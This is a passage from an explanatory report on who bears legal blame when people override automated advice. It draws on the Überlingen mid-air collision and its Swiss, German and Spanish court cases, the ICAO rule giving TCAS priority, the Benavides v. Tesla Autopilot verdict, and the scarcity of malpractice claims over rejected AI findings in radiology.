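| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alert: traffic | TCAS alert: traffic |
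| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS advisory: climb. The crew is starting to descend | TCAS advisory: descend. The pilot obeys about two seconds later |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS advisory: descend faster |
| 13 | | The crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS advisory: climb faster. The crew keeps descending | |

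The Tupolev's crew had been watching the other aircraft on a display for more than a minute. The controller's first instruction to descend took nearly eight seconds and ended at about the moment TCAS issued an instruction to climb. Three seconds later, the copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction. The instructor, who was in command, replied "He is guiding us down", referring to the controller. The copilot asked "descend?", and the pilot at the controls briefly pulled back. Then the controller repeated the instruction to descend, and the pilot pushed the nose down again. The copilot was sitting behind the pilots that night with no official function, and nobody pursued the objection.

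The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead on their right, when it was on their left. The controller, who worked for the Swiss company Skyguide, was managing the airspace alone because a colleague had gone to rest, as Skyguide's managers had allowed on quiet nights for years. The controller was covering two workstations and trying to telephone a nearby airport about a late arrival, but the phone system was faulty. Maintenance work had disabled a visual warning that the radar would normally have displayed about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to call Zurich, but could not get through.

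The crew's instructions were contradictory. One passage in the Tupolev's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory. Another described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions and TCAS as an aid when the crew had no contact with a controller. The pilots had taken a TCAS course but had never practised responding to an advisory in a simulator.

The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew flew against the TCAS advisory. It also named Skyguide's night staffing and the inconsistent rules on TCAS as systemic causes. The investigators could understand why the instructor thought the decision was correct, and they assumed the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. But they concluded that a crew in this position has no better basis for a decision than the advisory.

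The crew was therefore choosing between human and automatic advice, whereas the radiologist in the scan case relied on their own reading to reject a flag. In Kempt and Nagel's terms, the instructor already had a second opinion, the controller's, and it was wrong. The controller did not know about the TCAS advisories, which made this opinion unreliable in a way the crew could not detect.

### Who answered for the collision

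The Tupolev's pilots had died and could not explain their decision. German law limits the BFU's investigations to preventing future accidents, so the courts had to decide blame and compensation.

Swiss prosecutors charged eight Skyguide employees with negligent manslaughter. According to SKYbrary's *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* (2022), a summary on an aviation safety site, a court near Zurich convicted four of them in September 2007. Three managers received suspended one-year prison sentences, and the maintenance project leader received a suspended fine. The court acquitted the other four, including the controller who had gone to rest, partly because working alone at night had been common practice. Prosecutors did not charge the head of Skyguide, who they said had been unaware of the arrangements and had no direct responsibility.

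The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* reports that the managers had blamed the controllers, but the judge rejected the excuse that somebody else could have prevented the disaster. Swissinfo reports that the court also found that two controllers on duty could have avoided the collision.

The court convicted managers who had set the working conditions of the people nearest the failure, but it could not judge those people themselves. The pilots were dead, and in February 2004 a man who had lost family in the crash killed the controller who had been on duty. Although the outcome looks like the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, the trial shows only that managers can be convicted for the conditions behind an error. It does not show how the court would have divided blame between them and a surviving pilot.

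Skyguide paid settlements to victims' families in 2003 and 2004. In 2006, a German court held the German state responsible as well. DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006) reports that the court ruled this way because Germany had asked Skyguide to control the area but had never effectively transferred its duty to secure the airspace.

### The makers' defence that the advice was correct

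Relatives of 30 of the dead also sued two American makers of the warning system (TCAS), Honeywell and Aviation Communications and Surveillance Systems (ACSS), in Barcelona. The companies argued that the TCAS advisories had been correct and that the controller and the Russian pilots, not the product, had created the danger. A maker of bleed-detection software would use the same defence.

Spain's Supreme Court rejected this defence in *Sentencia 649/2014, de 13 de enero de 2015* (2015). It compared TCAS to airbags and seat belts, which protect people from dangers that others create. If a defect stops such a product from protecting people, the maker cannot escape liability by blaming whoever created the danger.

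One defect was that the makers' guide for pilots, which had shaped the airline's manual, did not state firmly enough that crews must follow a TCAS advisory even when it contradicts a controller. The BFU had noted that the guide described TCAS as a "back-up" to air traffic control. The court considered it foreseeable that a controller and TCAS would sometimes give opposite instructions, so the makers should have covered that situation clearly.

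TCAS also failed to adapt when the Tupolev descended, although its first advisory had been right. Its designers had anticipated that one crew might disobey, and the installed version included a function to reverse the advisory to the crew that was obeying. The Boeing should therefore have received an instruction to climb. It never did, so both aircraft continued to descend.

The BFU had found no evidence that TCAS malfunctioned on either aircraft, but the Spanish courts found a manufacturing defect. The Supreme Court struck out a finding of defective design because the makers had to build the version that aviation authorities had approved.

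A patient suing over the missed bleed could use the argument about instructions, claiming that a maker who knows radiologists reject many flags should include guidance on what to do before rejecting one. The argument about reversing the advisory is harder to apply, since bleed-detection software has nobody else to redirect. The nearest equivalent would be a product that was designed to send rejected flags to a second reader but did not send them.

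The court named the product's defects and the Zurich control centre's conduct as joint causes of the collision. It gave no share to the Tupolev's crew, although the crew had flown against the advice. Each maker's payment depended on the law of its home state:

| Party | Law the court applied | Amount owed per $100 of assessed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Honeywell | New Jersey: fault is divided only among parties to the lawsuit | $50 |
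| ACSS | Arizona: fault can also be assigned to outsiders, here the control centre | $25 |

The relatives could not recover the remaining $25 from either maker. They were also pursuing the control centre in Switzerland and had sued the airline in Spain.

### The rule on which instruction takes priority

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, had partly addressed the conflict in its training material before the crash. According to ICAO (2002), its training objectives from 1997 called for pilots to follow the advisory if a controller gave a conflicting instruction. But the BFU found that operating rules remained incomplete and partly contradictory.

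There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two airliners over Japan came within about 10 metres of each other, as FlightGlobal reports. A Boeing 747 pilot who had clearance to descend ignored an advisory to climb, while the other aircraft followed its advisory to descend. The aircraft avoided a collision only because the pilots could see each other. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) notes that the violent manoeuvres injured passengers and crew, and that in both incidents a controller's instruction had conflicted with the advisory.

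In November 2003, ICAO strengthened its procedures. Pilots must follow a TCAS advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Under the amended text, they must also not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Some other alarms, such as a warning that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, take precedence over TCAS.

Few professions require as much deference to a machine as this rule does. The Tupolev's crew probably thought they would have to justify disobeying the controller. Now a pilot who disobeys a controller to follow an advisory has a complete defence, while a pilot who rejects the advisory has to show that following it would have been dangerous.

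Such a rule suits TCAS for reasons that do not apply to bleed-detection software. TCAS coordinates the advisories it gives to two crews, so if one crew overrides its advisory, it can become dangerous for the other crew to follow theirs. Nothing similar happens when a radiologist rejects a flag. Pilots also have seconds to act, often cannot see the other aircraft, and may hear from a controller who does not know about the advisory. A radiologist can look at the images again, and may have an older scan or other information that the software lacks.

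The Tupolev's crew had about half a minute to work out which of two conflicting instructions to follow, using a manual that supported both choices. Hospitals whose staff may receive conflicting instructions should decide in advance which has priority and train staff to act on it.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. This driver-assistance system controls speed and keeps the car in its lane, but the driver remains responsible for watching the road. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

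McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. Tesla emphasised this in a statement to NPR, carried by WYSU (2025), and argued that a distracted driver had caused the crash and that Autopilot had nothing to do with it. But CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash* reports that McGee had expected the car to brake automatically. McGee was therefore overriding one part of the system while relying on another for protection.

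*Tesla challenges $243 million verdict in Autopilot death trial* reports that McGee, the driver, settled with the victims in a separate lawsuit, leaving Tesla as the defendant at trial. Tesla argued that the car had no design defect and that a carmaker should not have to pay for a driver's error. The victims' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued that Tesla shared responsibility because it had misrepresented what Autopilot could do and had deployed it unsafely. An exaggerated belief in Autopilot's abilities could help explain why a driver would look away from the road while pressing the accelerator.

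The jury reached its verdict on 1 August 2025, a date given in Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). It assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla, which left the driver with most of it. Electrek reports the damages:

| Part of the award | Amount | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the victims' losses | about $129 million | about $43 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
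| Total | about $329 million | about $243 million |

Most of what the jury ordered Tesla to pay is punitive damages rather than compensation for its share of fault for the crash. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the trial evidence more than supported it.

Tesla appealed to the federal court of appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation, a business-oriented legal group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punitive damages make no sense when the jury found the driver mainly responsible. But punitive damages depend on how badly the company itself behaved, and a company can behave badly even if its share of the fault is small. The group's more relevant objection is that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible.

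Several US states have asked the court to remove the punitive damages, or limit them to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, if it upholds Tesla's liability. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $129 million and the total to about $172 million. The appeal was pending as of 9 July 2026, according to the latest update in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

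The case fits the subject only in part. McGee pressed the accelerator while looking for a phone, not after judging that the road was clear, and the published accounts do not describe a correct recommendation that McGee considered and rejected. The system may also not have been right. If Autopilot would have driven into the intersection even without the pressure on the accelerator, the override did not replace a safe decision with a dangerous one.

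The verdict shows that a carmaker can still be liable after a driver overrides the system. In the driving experiments, by contrast, people put little blame on the car or its maker after an override. Participants read about a car that had made a safe decision, whereas the jury heard evidence about how Tesla had designed and promoted Autopilot.

A similar dispute could arise from a crash in Texas in which a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. A court would still have to consider why the driver did so and whether the car's design or marketing contributed.

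### Malpractice claims over rejected findings

The published evidence contains no court judgment on a doctor who rejected a correct AI finding. Mansi and Riedl searched two American databases of AI and health litigation for lawsuits, and a public register of AI incidents for other harms. None of the 31 entries they analysed involved a malpractice claim over a decision a doctor made with AI.

That is weak evidence that no such claim exists, because the collection was not meant to be complete. The databases might also miss a claim if its court papers describe a missed bleed without mentioning the software. Some entries cover the same lawsuit, so there are fewer than 31 separate disputes.

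Older cases about simpler software more closely resemble an expert overriding a correct AI system. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court allowed a claim against a pharmacy that had supplied a painkiller to a woman with known drug allergies. The court held that a pharmacy with that knowledge has a duty to warn the patient or the doctor. The principle could extend to a professional who receives a specific, correct software warning and does nothing. But an AI's flag is an uncertain reading of an image, unlike a known allergy in a patient's record.

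In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a claim that a badly designed ordering screen had misled hospital staff and left a patient without the continuous oxygen monitoring the doctor intended. The case may help patients who blame a confusing display, but nobody in it overrode a correct recommendation.

Mansi and Riedl suggest several reasons for the lack of malpractice claims. One is that many doctors were not yet using AI for clinical decisions. In a survey they cite of more than 1,200 primary care physicians, 23% used it for decision support. Low use is a weaker explanation for radiologists, who adopted such software earlier. Hospitals may also withdraw poor products before anyone sues, but that could not explain the lack of claims in cases where the software was right.

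A more convincing reason is that patients often do not know an AI was involved. A patient told that a radiologist missed a bleed has no particular reason to ask whether software had found it. The patient's lawyer may discover that the software flagged the bleed only after starting a claim and obtaining the hospital's records. The lawsuit would then begin as an ordinary missed-diagnosis case and become an override case later.

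In most of the disputes that Mansi and Riedl found, an organisation such as an insurer had used AI in place of a doctor's judgment. In several lawsuits, elderly patients complain that an insurer relied on predicted recovery times to stop paying for their care, even when their doctors had documented that they needed it for longer. Such cases may teach courts to examine algorithms closely, but they provide little guidance on how to judge an expert who should have followed one.

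### What lawsuits leave out

Many disputes settle before anyone decides who was at fault. Tesla reportedly refused to settle for $60 million before the Benavides verdict. Had it accepted, there would be no jury finding on how to divide fault between the driver and the company. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that the company settled another case over a fatal crash. Settled cases may differ systematically from those that reach a verdict, because a company has more reason to settle when it expects to lose.

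Successful overrides leave even less trace. The Moscow radiologists' reports contradicted 305 of the software's flags, and only 12 of those flags were correct, so at most 12 patients could have sued over a missed bleed that the software had found. Someone who studied only those lawsuits would conclude that contradicting the software is always a mistake.

Aviation depends less on lawsuits for evidence because it also monitors ordinary flights. ICAO could cite monitoring programmes that showed TCAS had improved safety in many real events. The Spanish Supreme Court said the function for reversing an advisory existed because a known proportion of pilots did not obey advisories. A hospital could get similar evidence by reviewing a sample of the AI flags its clinicians rejected.

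A verdict also depends on the law, the parties and the evidence in that case. Honeywell and ACSS faced the same claim over one collision, but one owed twice as much as the other because its home state had a different rule on absent parties. In Florida, one jury arrived at the 33% share after considering a driver who was speeding and looking for a phone. The figure does not show how much weight the jurors gave to the driver's use of the accelerator, so it cannot be treated as the standard share for a carmaker whose customer overrides the system. The case would be different if the driver had been watching the road and had pressed the accelerator to escape a lorry behind, even if the car's data showed the same override.
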